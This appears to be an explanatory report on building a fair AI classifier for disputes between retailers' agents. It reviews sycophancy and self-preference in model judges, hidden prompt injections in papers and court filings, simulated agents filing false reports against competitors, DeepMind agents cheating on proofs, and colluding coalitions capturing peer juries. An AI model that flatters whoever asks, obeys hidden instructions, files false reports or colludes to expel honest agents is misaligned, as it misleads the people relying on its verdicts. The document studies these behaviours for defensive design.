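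Sycophancy covers several behaviours, and Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) complain in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that the term has no consistent definition. One benchmark ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of a group of models, while *ELEPHANT* ranked it the least. An operator therefore can't choose a model from a published ranking. For a public classifier, the important question is whether the verdict depends on who asks. *FIGS* (2026) criticises several of the *ELEPHANT* scores for counting warmth as sycophancy, but considers *ELEPHANT*'s test with both sides of a conflict more direct.

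Sycophancy may also be more common when a conversation is about someone who is not taking part in it. In an Anthropic analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations about personal guidance but in 25% of those about relationships.

### Both sides of one quarrel

Cheng and colleagues tested models on both sides of the same quarrel, using posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole?, where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the narrator was at fault. They took 1,591 posts whose narrators the readers had cleared and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. Eleven models judged each version and could answer only "at fault" or "not at fault". On average, they cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 65%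 for DeepSeek-V3.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 of these pairs. In one pair, a 15-year-old complains that a parent went out for drinks without making dinner, and the parent describes the evening as a much-needed night out with colleagues. Klem and Peters submitted every story through both the API and the consumer website.

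| Model | Cleared both sides, developer interface | Cleared both sides, consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The study can't identify what causes the gap, though consumer websites add their own instructions, often to make the model warmer. An operator that tests the developer interface learns little about the answers a trading partner's staff will get from the website. The results also become outdated quickly. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT-5.3 as its default model while Klem and Peters were still collecting data.

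These percentages need a baseline, because they mix favouritism with general leniency and random variation. A model that tossed a coin for each story would clear both narrators in 25% of pairs, and one that cleared 70% of narrators at random would do so in 49%. Random variation probably explains little of the website results, because three runs agreed on whether the model had cleared both sides in 91% of cases. Leniency could explain more, because DeepSeek cleared both sides 82% of the time and so must have cleared at least 82% of narrators overall.

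*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52% of the retold stories had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. If a story omits the worst thing its narrator did, "not at fault" may be a reasonable answer. The forum's readers never voted on the retold versions, so the test doesn't establish that people would have done better. But parties to a real dispute also leave out details, so a classifier that is given each party's account separately will clear both, even if it isn't sycophantic.

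### When the losing party objects

Sycophancy can also make a model reverse a verdict it has already given. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose the better chatbot answer in each of 100 pairs. Repeating the question changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. They then argued for the answer the model had rejected, either only expressing doubt, claiming that experts disagreed, or offering reasons. The models reversed 49% of their verdicts overall, and 74% when told that experts disagreed.

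Most reversals made the verdict worse. Human preferences were available for 86 of the pairs, and the models' initial verdicts agreed with them 68% of the time. The objections overturned 45% of the correct verdicts and 54% of the incorrect ones. About 31% of all verdicts (0.68 × 0.45) therefore went from right to wrong, and 17% (0.32 × 0.54) went from wrong to right, so 64% of the reversals introduced an error.

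In a second version of the experiment, the objection supported an answer chosen without regard to the model's verdict, so it sometimes agreed with the model. Only 19% of verdicts changed, or 32% when the objector claimed authority, and the changes did not favour the answer the objection supported. The models seem to have reacted mainly to being challenged. The first version is closer to a real dispute, because a losing party always argues against the existing verdict. If the retailer and the supplier can both keep objecting, whoever objects last has an advantage.

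The models rated their confidence at 70 or more out of 100 for every verdict, including those they later reversed. After a reversal, they usually gave new reasons that shared few words with the old ones. An enforcer who saw only the final verdict and its reasons could not tell that an objection had produced them.

Both models are old, and choosing the better chatbot answer is a looser task than applying a published rule. An operator can run the same experiment on its own classifier, but it also needs to test whether the classifier accepts valid objections, since a model that ignored every objection would have a low reversal rate and keep its mistakes. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* measures whether a model accepts correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. In the retailer's case, one objection could point to a real log entry that the first verdict overlooked, and another could assert that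 "leading competition lawyers" disagree. Only the objection based on the log entry should change the verdict. In actual use, the operator can end the conversation after each verdict, so that the model judges any new version of the case without access to the earlier exchange.

### A judge related to the accused

The classifier may favour the accused agent even when that agent did not ask for the verdict. Models tend to rate their own output more highly than other judges do, which researchers call self-preference. Since most agents run on one of a few model families, the retailer's agent could easily share a model with the classifier. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several explanations for self-preference. One is familiarity, since a model assigns a higher probability to text that resembles its own and may rate probable text as better.

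A model's bias towards its own answers is hard to measure, because a model that gives its own answers high marks may just write good ones. In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addressed this by comparing each judge's ranking of an answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, yet Qwen ranked them higher than the other judges did.

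The size of self-preference varies by model. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found it in five of six judges, with almost none in Claude Haiku 4.5. An earlier study found it strong in the same model for programming answers and reversed for medical ones.

*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, comes closer to a classifier's task because its judges decided whether a response was unacceptable. Across 7,489 decisions, judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family, after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how well each model behaved.

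All of this concerns written answers, whereas much of the retailer's file is dates and order records. But the agent wrote its recorded reasons itself, in prose, and the hardest clause in the rule, whether the message influenced the decision, depends heavily on those reasons.

An operator can measure a judge's leniency towards its own model family by comparing two judges on the same cases. Suppose a judge from family A returns "forbidden" in 20% of cases involving family A's agents and 30% of cases involving family B's. The ten-point gap might only mean that family A's agents behave better. If a judge from a third family returns "forbidden" in 27% and 31% of the same cases, better behaviour accounts for about four of the ten points, and the other six suggest leniency.

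A party's identity and language may also affect the verdict. Klem and Peters summarise one earlier study that found differences between Arabic and English, and another in which models were particularly sycophantic towards users described as Hispanic. Both studies measured agreement with the user, and it is unclear how far their findings apply to a verdict about two companies. An association whose members work in several languages would have to test this itself.

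### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to replace "I" with "the retailer", but rewriting the stories in the third person made little difference when Cheng and colleagues tried it. The share of pairs in which GPT-4o cleared both sides fell from 40% to 35%. The share fell from 68% to 64% for a small Llama model and rose from 67% to 68% for a larger one. The effect is probably small because the rewritten story still contains only what its narrator chose to include.

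Third-person wording can change many verdicts without making them more impartial. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four older models on 2,939 disputes from the same forum. Retelling a dispute in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, while trivial edits changed 7.5%, about as many as repeating the question did. The new verdicts more often blamed everybody or nobody. An operator that adopts the third person should use it for every case and test it against human labels before assuming it is fairer.

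In that study, adding a sentence in the narrator's defence, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", raised the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points. In one dispute, the narrator had questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea even though it made her anxious. With the added sentence, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator. A classifier can therefore be biased against the party that asks, so a test has to check for bias both for and against that party.

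The form of the request made a larger difference. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38% of cases when instructed to choose a verdict, but in 9% when given only the story, to which they tended to respond with support and practical advice. This favours using a classifier with a fixed set of verdicts over having a trading partner paste the retailer's account into a chatbot and ask what it thinks.

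Cheng and colleagues found that instructing models to be less agreeable worked badly. A plain instruction removed all reassurance, even where it was appropriate, and adding "when it is appropriate to do so" led models to apply the instruction almost everywhere or almost nowhere. Further training worked better. The most successful version taught a model to value responsibility and reduced the rate at which it cleared both sides to 23%, but that model could answer only yes or no. Models that reason at length may also be less partial. Wang measured 49% for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and 66% for DeepSeek-V3.

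Hiding identities does little to reduce self-preference. When *The Judge Is Not Impartial* revealed which model had written each answer, the bias fell by only about 8%. The judges evidently favoured their own output even without being told which answers were theirs. Hiding company names is still worthwhile because it addresses a different bias and takes no extra work.

Joint submission addresses the problem of one-sided accounts by having both parties put theirs into one file. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested something similar with multiple-choice questions. A model gave an answer and was then shown a conflicting one, either as an objection from the user or alongside its own answer for comparison. Models accepted the conflicting answer more often when it came from the user. A casual "I think the answer is C" swayed them more than a formal critique did. The questions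 had known answers and the models are from 2025 or earlier, but the result supports showing the model both accounts at once, with neither party speaking as the user.

### Swapping roles in the retailer's case

A swapped-role test exchanges the parties' positions and leaves everything that matters under the rule unchanged. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) uses a version of this test for factual questions. The prompt describes a bet either between the user and a friend or between two of the user's friends, so any change in the answer can be attributed to the user's stake. For the retailer's case, the operator can prepare pairs of files that differ in one respect.

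| First version | Second version | Verdict should |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer submits the file | The supplier submits the file | Stay the same |
| The retailer's account comes first | The supplier's account comes first | Stay the same |
| The official belongs to party A, and the supplier backed party B | The parties are exchanged | Stay the same |
| The agent's reasons in its own words | The same reasons, reworded by a model from another family | Stay the same |
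| The file is in English | The file is in Spanish | Stay the same |
| No court has ruled against the supplier | A court had already found labour violations | Change to "permitted" |

The last pair catches a model that passes the others by returning the same verdict whatever it receives.

One case is too few to reveal a modest bias. If the model returned "forbidden" in 12 of 20 runs for the supplier and 7 of 20 for the retailer, the difference could easily be chance. The operator should therefore repeat the test on many cases. Suppose that it submits 200 cases twice, once in the name of the accused and once in the name of the accuser, and gets these verdicts:

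| | Accuser asks: forbidden | Accuser asks: permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Accused asks: forbidden | 88 | 4 |
| Accused asks: permitted | 24 | 84 |

The verdict changes in 28 of the 200 cases, a flip rate of 14%. In 24 cases each party gets the answer it wants, and in 4 each gets the opposite. If the changes were random, they would split roughly evenly, and 24 or more would favour the asker only about once in 11,000 tests. The net advantage of asking is (24 − 4) / 200, or 10 percentage points.

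The operator can remove this advantage by leaving the submitter's name out of the prompt. One of the two accounts has to come first, but the operator can put the retailer's first in ten of the 20 official runs and the supplier's first in the other ten. If the majority verdict differs between the two halves, it should publish "unclear". The agent's own words are harder to neutralise, because rewording them may remove a familiar style but may also remove the detail that shows why the agent dropped the supplier.

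## Guarding against parties who want a particular verdict

Sycophancy can bias a verdict without anybody intending it. But because a retailer can lose its trading partners over a verdict, some people also have a reason to influence it deliberately, and the operator has to expect them to try.

### Who gains from a wrong verdict

The retailer wants a verdict of "permitted" whatever its agent did, while a rival retailer wants "forbidden" because a boycott would weaken a competitor. Even the operator may prefer one result. Several rivals can also coordinate their reports to look like independent confirmation, or try to fill a jury with sympathisers.

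| What a party can influence | The retailer might | A rival might |
|---|---|---|
| The facts reported | Omit the official's complaint about the election | Omit the labour allegation |
| The text submitted | Include remarks addressed to the model | Describe a request as a threat |
| The question asked | Ask whether agents may avoid suppliers accused of mistreating workers | Ask whether agents may take orders from politicians |
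| The decision to report | Stay silent | Report this retailer but not an ally that did the same |

Both questions in the third row have correct answers, but neither is about this case. The retailer could advertise a "permitted" verdict on a general question as if it cleared its agent. Publishing the full question and the case number with every verdict makes this easy to expose.

Selective reporting is harder to detect, because every verdict can be correct. Suppose two retailers each break the rule ten times a year, but others report nine of the first retailer's violations and only one of the second's. Even if the classifier judges every report correctly, the first retailer will appear to break the rule nine times as often.

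### Instructions hidden in submissions

Scientists have already tried to influence model judges. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that 17 research papers contained instructions to any AI system that reviewed them, written in text that software could read but people could not see. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries (Crouse, 2025, *Hidden AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Papers Only Positive Comments*). Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers. Ten simply demanded a positive review, and three outlined in detail which strengths to praise and which weaknesses to treat as minor.

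Some authors defended the instructions as traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin replies that a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by making the model review a different paper. All 18 instructions favoured the author. An association could apply the same test to hidden text in a retailer's file.

It is unclear how often such instructions work. Lin cites a 2024 experiment in which they raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own test they had no effect when the model was asked for critical comments. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some models remain highly vulnerable while others are considerably more resistant. An operator therefore needs to test its own model and repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt.

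Lin also points out that authors can remove an instruction after review, so only some of the attempts are visible in public papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a hidden instruction that a researcher found in a preprint, the early public version of a paper, but that was missing from the journal's version. The article also reports that a publisher has retracted a biomechanics paper that contained a hidden instruction.

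Litigants have tried prompt injection too. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) describes a man in Connecticut who hid instructions to AI systems in his court filings. A person at the court noticed unusual white space. The court does not use AI to process documents, so the instructions could not have worked, but the judge punished the attempt anyway. He reasoned that parties must make their arguments in the open so the other side can respond. The man, who called his instructions an "audit" of the court, lost the right to file electronically (SC Media, *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection*, 2026). In a Brazilian case, the court's own AI detected the hidden text, and the lawyers were fined about $16,000 (Tom's Hardware, *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*).

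Lin recommends comparing the text that software extracts from a document with the text visible in an image of the page. The association's operator could run this check on every file, give the model only the visible text, and show that text to both parties. The operator should also penalise hidden instructions whether or not they worked, as the Connecticut judge did, because otherwise a party would risk nothing by trying.

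### False reports against competitors

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when agents can report each other. They built three simulated environments. In the first, marketing agents wrote posts and competed for votes from 64 simulated users. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and simulated users chose the better answer. In the third, agents fished in a shared lake, where overfishing could destroy the stock. Each environment had written rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising policies, and each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds.

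Half the agents were good and half were bad. The researchers made some of the bad agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They made others by instructing a model to win by any means, and in some versions they also encouraged it to use reports as a weapon.

Under the simplest mechanism, any report immediately removed the reported agent. The bad agents broke the rules but also reported competitors that had done nothing wrong. One of the specially trained agents wrote in its reasoning that "it's always good to eliminate competition", though no one had trained these agents to abuse reports. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the mechanism removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

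In the fishing environment, the same bad agents reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest, because another agent's overfishing left fewer fish for them. A marketing agent, by contrast, gains when any competitor is removed, and the retailer's rivals are more like the marketing agents. When the researchers instead used agents told to win at all costs, false reports eliminated most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

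Four other mechanisms used a small language model to check reports against the accused agent's recent actions. The table shows how well each mechanism separated the specially trained bad agents from the good ones. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher is better.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check every report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
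| Check, and remove the reporter if the report fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Give reporters a reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing reporters whose reports failed was the best mechanism when the bad agents had explicit instructions to abuse reporting, because their many false reports revealed them. But the penalty for an honest mistake was as severe as the penalty for repeated lying, and among the chatbots in the table the mechanism did worse than chance.

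The last mechanism in the table calculates each reporter's reliability from v, the number of its reports that passed the check, and f, the number that failed:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

A new reporter starts with a reliability of 2/3, which falls to 1/3 after one failed report and 1/6 after a second. When several agents report the same target, the system adds up their reliabilities and runs a check only if the total reaches 2/3. A new reporter can therefore trigger a check alone. Reporters are never removed for a failed report, but one with a failed report needs support from others to trigger a check.

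The simpler reliability score counts each failed report once, so the last term in the formula is just f. A reporter can then offset each false report with two true ones, so 100 of its 300 reports could be false without its reliability ending below 2/3. With escalating penalties, it needs 6 true reports to offset one false report, 18 to offset two and 36 to offset three, so only nine of its 300 reports could be false.

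At the same rate of removing bad agents, the best mechanism wrongly removed about half as many good agents as the simplest one. The simplest one is a low baseline because it expels a member on a single unchecked accusation, which no sensible association would do. Checking every report without a reliability score sometimes worked better than the escalating version, either slightly or clearly, for example against marketing and chatbot agents told only to win. But the escalating version ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent, which matters to an operator that does not know what type of bad agent to expect.

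Escalation has a drawback that would hardly show up in 15 rounds. The formula treats every failed report as false, even if the checker made the mistake. Suppose a trade union files only true reports and the checker wrongly rejects one in ten. The union's reliability is 0.60 after 30 reports and 0.36 after 100, so the most active honest reporters eventually lose their influence. An association could avoid this by letting failed reports expire after a year or two.

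The experiment also left out attempts to manipulate the checker. The checker could judge from visible actions, such as posts and catches, whereas the retailer's case depends on why an agent acted. For violations that nobody reports, Ye and Steinhardt suggest occasionally requiring each agent to review a randomly chosen agent. This would also help against selective reporting, because rivals could no longer choose every target.

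### Why openness invites gaming

Shared enforcement needs predictable verdicts. If anyone can query the classifier, honest agents can check that their plans follow the rules. But dishonest agents can also use it to search for the worst conduct it will permit, or for a description of forbidden conduct that it will label "permitted".

*Strategic Classification* (2015) models this as a game in which one player chooses a classifier and the other responds to it. Suppose the association's classifier scores each case from 0 to 100 for political influence and forbids anything above 60, and that careful wording can lower a score by 10 points. A retailer whose plain account would score 68 submits one that scores 58. The operator can anticipate this by lowering the limit to 50, so that the reworded account is still forbidden. But an honest retailer that scores 55 must then reword its account too, or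 its permitted conduct will be classified as forbidden.

The operator could keep adjusting the limit. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) describes a firm that repeatedly updates its published rule as people adapt, until the rule is the best response to their gaming. For a public classifier, each update changes verdicts that enforcers were relying on.

Secrecy is the usual alternative, and it has drawbacks even for a private classifier. People who don't know the rule still try to work it out and game it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra error from hiding a classifier designed to withstand gaming, and proves that hiding it does increase error under certain conditions. One reason is that the designer can anticipate how people will respond to a rule they know, but not to their various guesses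 about it. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) similarly concludes that hiding random choices reduces the designer's control over people's behaviour.

Openness can also be useful because some parties respond to a rule by improving their conduct. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) shows that a decision-maker can gain from publishing its rule if people respond by improving the outcome it cares about. If the retailer learns where the boundary lies and stops passing officials' letters to its purchasing agent, the rule has worked. The association only needs to prevent retailers from changing the description without changing the conduct.

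Such changes can be very effective. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) used feedback from AI reviewers to revise how papers presented their work, without altering any experiment or result. Within eight rounds of revision, 75.1% of the papers gained at least one point on a ten-point scale. Emphasising strengths worked better than answering criticisms, which often backfired. The effect on a public classifier might be smaller, because presentation has less room to influence a verdict under a specific rule than a score for a paper's quality.

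### Comparing the responses

Limiting queries slows the search for a favourable wording. If one wording in ten would turn "forbidden" into "permitted", a party that tries 20 wordings has an 88% chance of finding one, and a party limited to three has a 27% chance. But five cooperating companies with three queries each have a 79% chance. The limit also does nothing if the model and prompt are public, because anyone can run a private copy. A party doesn't always need to query the classifier, either. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewording abstracts without knowing which model would review them raised ratings by 1.31 points out of ten with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini, for about $1 per paper.

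Logging queries has the same gap, but it burdens honest users less than a strict limit does. If the retailer tested 20 versions of its account before submitting one, the operator could show the earlier versions to whoever reviews the case. A cautious company may ask often, so many queries do not prove bad faith. The log would contain business plans, so the operator should keep it confidential unless a dispute arises.

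Delayed publication means releasing answers on fixed dates, say once a week. A party that needs each answer before it can improve the next wording would then need eight weeks for eight rounds. It could still submit many wordings at once, so a delay works only together with a limit on submissions. The delay would also leave honest agents that have to buy something today without help, and a boycott would start later.

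Records that the parties do not control are a stronger defence, because they leave the parties less to describe. The association can take the date of the last order from a payment provider and the court findings from a public register, and it can ask the official's office for a copy of the letter. The operator writes the standard text itself, so a party cannot search for a more favourable wording of these facts. But only the retailer has the agent's reasons. The association could require members to deposit their agents' logs with an outside firm as the agents write them. The retailer could not then rewrite the reasons after a complaint, though the agent might still have recorded a false one.

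A reliability score does little to deter a supplier that expects to file only one report, or a rival that can report under a new name, but a fine or a forfeited deposit might. Suppose a rival would gain $100,000 from a boycott and a false report has a 10% chance of causing one. Filing the report is then worth $10,000 on average. If the operator could fine the rival after every failed attempt, a fine of just over $11,000 would remove the incentive. If it can prove dishonesty in only one failed attempt in five, the fine has to exceed $55,000. A small supplier with a true complaint might then stay silent for fear of being fined for a mistake, so the association should fine reporters only when its records show that they lied, for example by altering the official's letter.

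## Choosing between one model and a panel

Even if an operator freezes the text of a case and stops the parties from tampering with it, the verdict will still depend on which model judges it. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, had three models judge the same 5,000 chatbot responses against OpenAI's published rules for its own models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as violations or as ambiguous, while o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Pairs of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but for three or more raters, was 0.42. Newer models have replaced all three, and the test was hard because every request forced a choice between two values.

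Claude had the higher figure, but it was not stricter in every case. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. Claude counted this as a violation because leaving out established theories made the curriculum less factual, but o3 did not, because nothing in it was false. In another case, the chatbot explained how banks assess loan applications. o3 counted the lack of a disclaimer about financial advice as a violation, while Claude found no violation. An operator therefore can't correct for a strict model by making it slightly more lenient in every case. Switching models would change which companies lose their trading partners, even if the number of boycotts stayed the same.

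Average scores can hide such differences. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI companies' models follow their developers' published rules, using GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash as judges. A company's score was much the same whether its own model judged or the researchers averaged all three judges' scores. Strict and lenient verdicts can cancel out in an average, but not for a retailer that receives only one verdict.

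Some errors would remain whichever models did the judging. One OpenAI rule tells a chatbot to respond to a dangerous situation with a disclaimer and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that the judges marked down responses that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR would have prevented the harm the rule was about. The judges had read a badly worded rule literally.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

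A panel is a group of models that judge the same case, and the operator combines their verdicts, usually by majority vote. The mathematical argument for panels is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If every judge is right more than half the time and errs independently of the others, the majority verdict becomes more accurate as the panel grows, approaching 100% accuracy.

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%.

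| Accuracy of each judge | Panel of three | Panel of five | Panel of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

In the last row, a bigger panel is worse. This can happen even with good models, because a model that is right 80% of the time overall may be right only 40% of the time on a particular rule.

The theorem also depends on the judges being independent. Suppose that the three judges all give the same answer in half of cases and answer independently in the other half. Their majority is then right in 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 89.6% = 84.8% of cases, which is half the improvement over a single judge that full independence would give. Adding more judges correlated in the same way could never raise the figure above 90%.

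*Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes through jurors on the Solana blockchain, relies on Condorcet's formula but treats independence as an approximation. It lists things that make jurors err together, including shared sources of information and evidence that one operator has shaped. Both apply to a panel of language models, because developers train the models on much of the same text and every model would receive the same file about the retailer.

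### How often models err together

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested the assumption that models on a panel make errors independently. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer to each of the 1,000 questions was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The models were right about 68% of the time on average. With the same error patterns, nine independent judges would have reached about 94% by majority vote, but the panel reached only 72.0%. The best single model, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

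Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or 2.2 votes. Five judges give almost two votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above 2.6.

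All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The models often made the same mistake of reporting a contradiction where people found none. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

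Kohli chose many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But this can't fully explain the result, because the same calculation gave human annotators 5.8 effective votes. The result also extends beyond puzzles about sentences. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not reliably identify which one. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

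Forecasting shows a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people to between 1.9 and 2.5.

Models from different companies still make many of the same errors, which limits the benefit of combining them in a panel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points on that leaderboard and by 7 on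 another. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies. An operator that chooses the best available models for a panel is therefore likely to get models that make the same mistakes.

Models with different names may still behave alike. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

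Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, derives a limit on any voting rule. If all the models on a panel are wrong at once in a share β of cases, no vote among them can be right in more than 1 − β. In a study of 67 models from 21 providers, β was 5.2% for open-ended mathematics, although a statistical model that allowed for correlated errors predicted 2.3%. Chen concludes that a panel benefits from members that fail on different questions, and that adding members does little by itself.

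Panels compare better with an average judge than with the best one. Kohli's panel was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than its average member and almost 8 points more accurate than its worst. An operator that doesn't know which model is best would gain from a panel because it protects against choosing a poor one. But an operator with labelled test cases can find the best model, at least for the rules it has tested.

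A wrongly accused retailer would not be much safer if each trading partner chose its own model. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, the figure would have been 0.3%.

### Where the models agree and people do not

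Errors shared by the models on a panel are a problem when a case has a right answer. A panel can also hide one of two defensible readings of a rule.

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three trained examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar examination, all using the same question, model answer and official grading regulation. People and models agreed closely on the ten essays where the regulation settled how to grade. The other five essays answered a question about when a director's acts bind a company. Some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the code that justified it, and the regulation does not specify how serious that omission is. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

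Of the 26 models, 22 scored the contested answers in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. Three scored between the lenient examiners and the strict one. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came close to the strict examiner, and only inconsistently. Across all 15 essays, three leading models agreed with each other more than the three examiners did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 versus 0.36).

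There is little evidence of how widespread this is, because the dispute involved a handful of answers to one question and one dissenting examiner. But the pattern held for large and small models from many companies, so a more varied panel would not have added the missing interpretation. Operators usually choose the models that agree best with a human majority, which would make the problem worse by excluding any model that shares the minority's view.

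Suppose the rule forbids giving in to threats, and the official in the retailer's case had written only "we will remember who our friends are". Three of the ten trading partners might see a threat where all the models see none, or the reverse. A unanimous panel would make the rule look clear, yet a boycott that needs eight partners would fail if those three acted on their own reading. The operator should therefore ask people as well as models whether a rule is clear. Zhang and colleagues found that disagreement among models often points to a defect in the rules, but the Thai study is a reason not to treat agreement among models as proof that the rules have no defect.

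### Juries that a coalition can capture

So far the judges have been honest. In a market of agents, some of the judges may work for the parties.

In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents were supposed to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a way to cheat and that the whole problem set was gone 27 minutes later. About a quarter of the agents responded by auditing others, boycotting them or filing complaints. Google DeepMind studied these responses afterward, although nobody had set out to test them.

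A second DeepMind paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, examined formal ways to punish cheats in a system of the same size. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) describes more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions. Without the governance mechanisms, between 44% and 50% of proofs were fraudulent. With them, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof tested and expelled every offender without punishing an honest agent. But when about half the agents colluded, they could win control of the peer juries and vote to expel honest members. Such a coalition found it harder to capture juries that were independent or had a designated "police" role.

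Condorcet's arithmetic suggests why a coalition is dangerous once it includes half the agents. If an operator draws jurors at random and 30% of the agents belong to the coalition, it will hold a majority on 22% of three-member juries and 10% of nine-member juries. At 50% it controls half of all juries, whatever their size, and above 50% its chance of a majority rises with jury size. The coalition can then increase its share by expelling honest agents. If it has 50 of 100 agents and expels ten honest ones, it holds 56% of the remaining votes.

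The mathematical setting also favoured honest jurors, since a program can check a formal proof. No such check can establish whether the official's letter influenced the retailer's agent, so a dishonest juror in that case could vote for an ally without obviously lying.

For the retailers' association, a peer jury would be a panel of models supplied by its own members. If half of those members expected to face similar complaints, they could protect one another. An independent jury would be a panel chosen by an outside body before the dispute arose. If anyone may join a panel, one company can also register many agents. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems for trade between agents, reports that the arbitration service Kleros ties the chance of becoming a juror to how much money a participant stakes, so dividing the same stake among ten identities gains nothing. A rich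 coalition can still increase its chance of being selected by staking more money.

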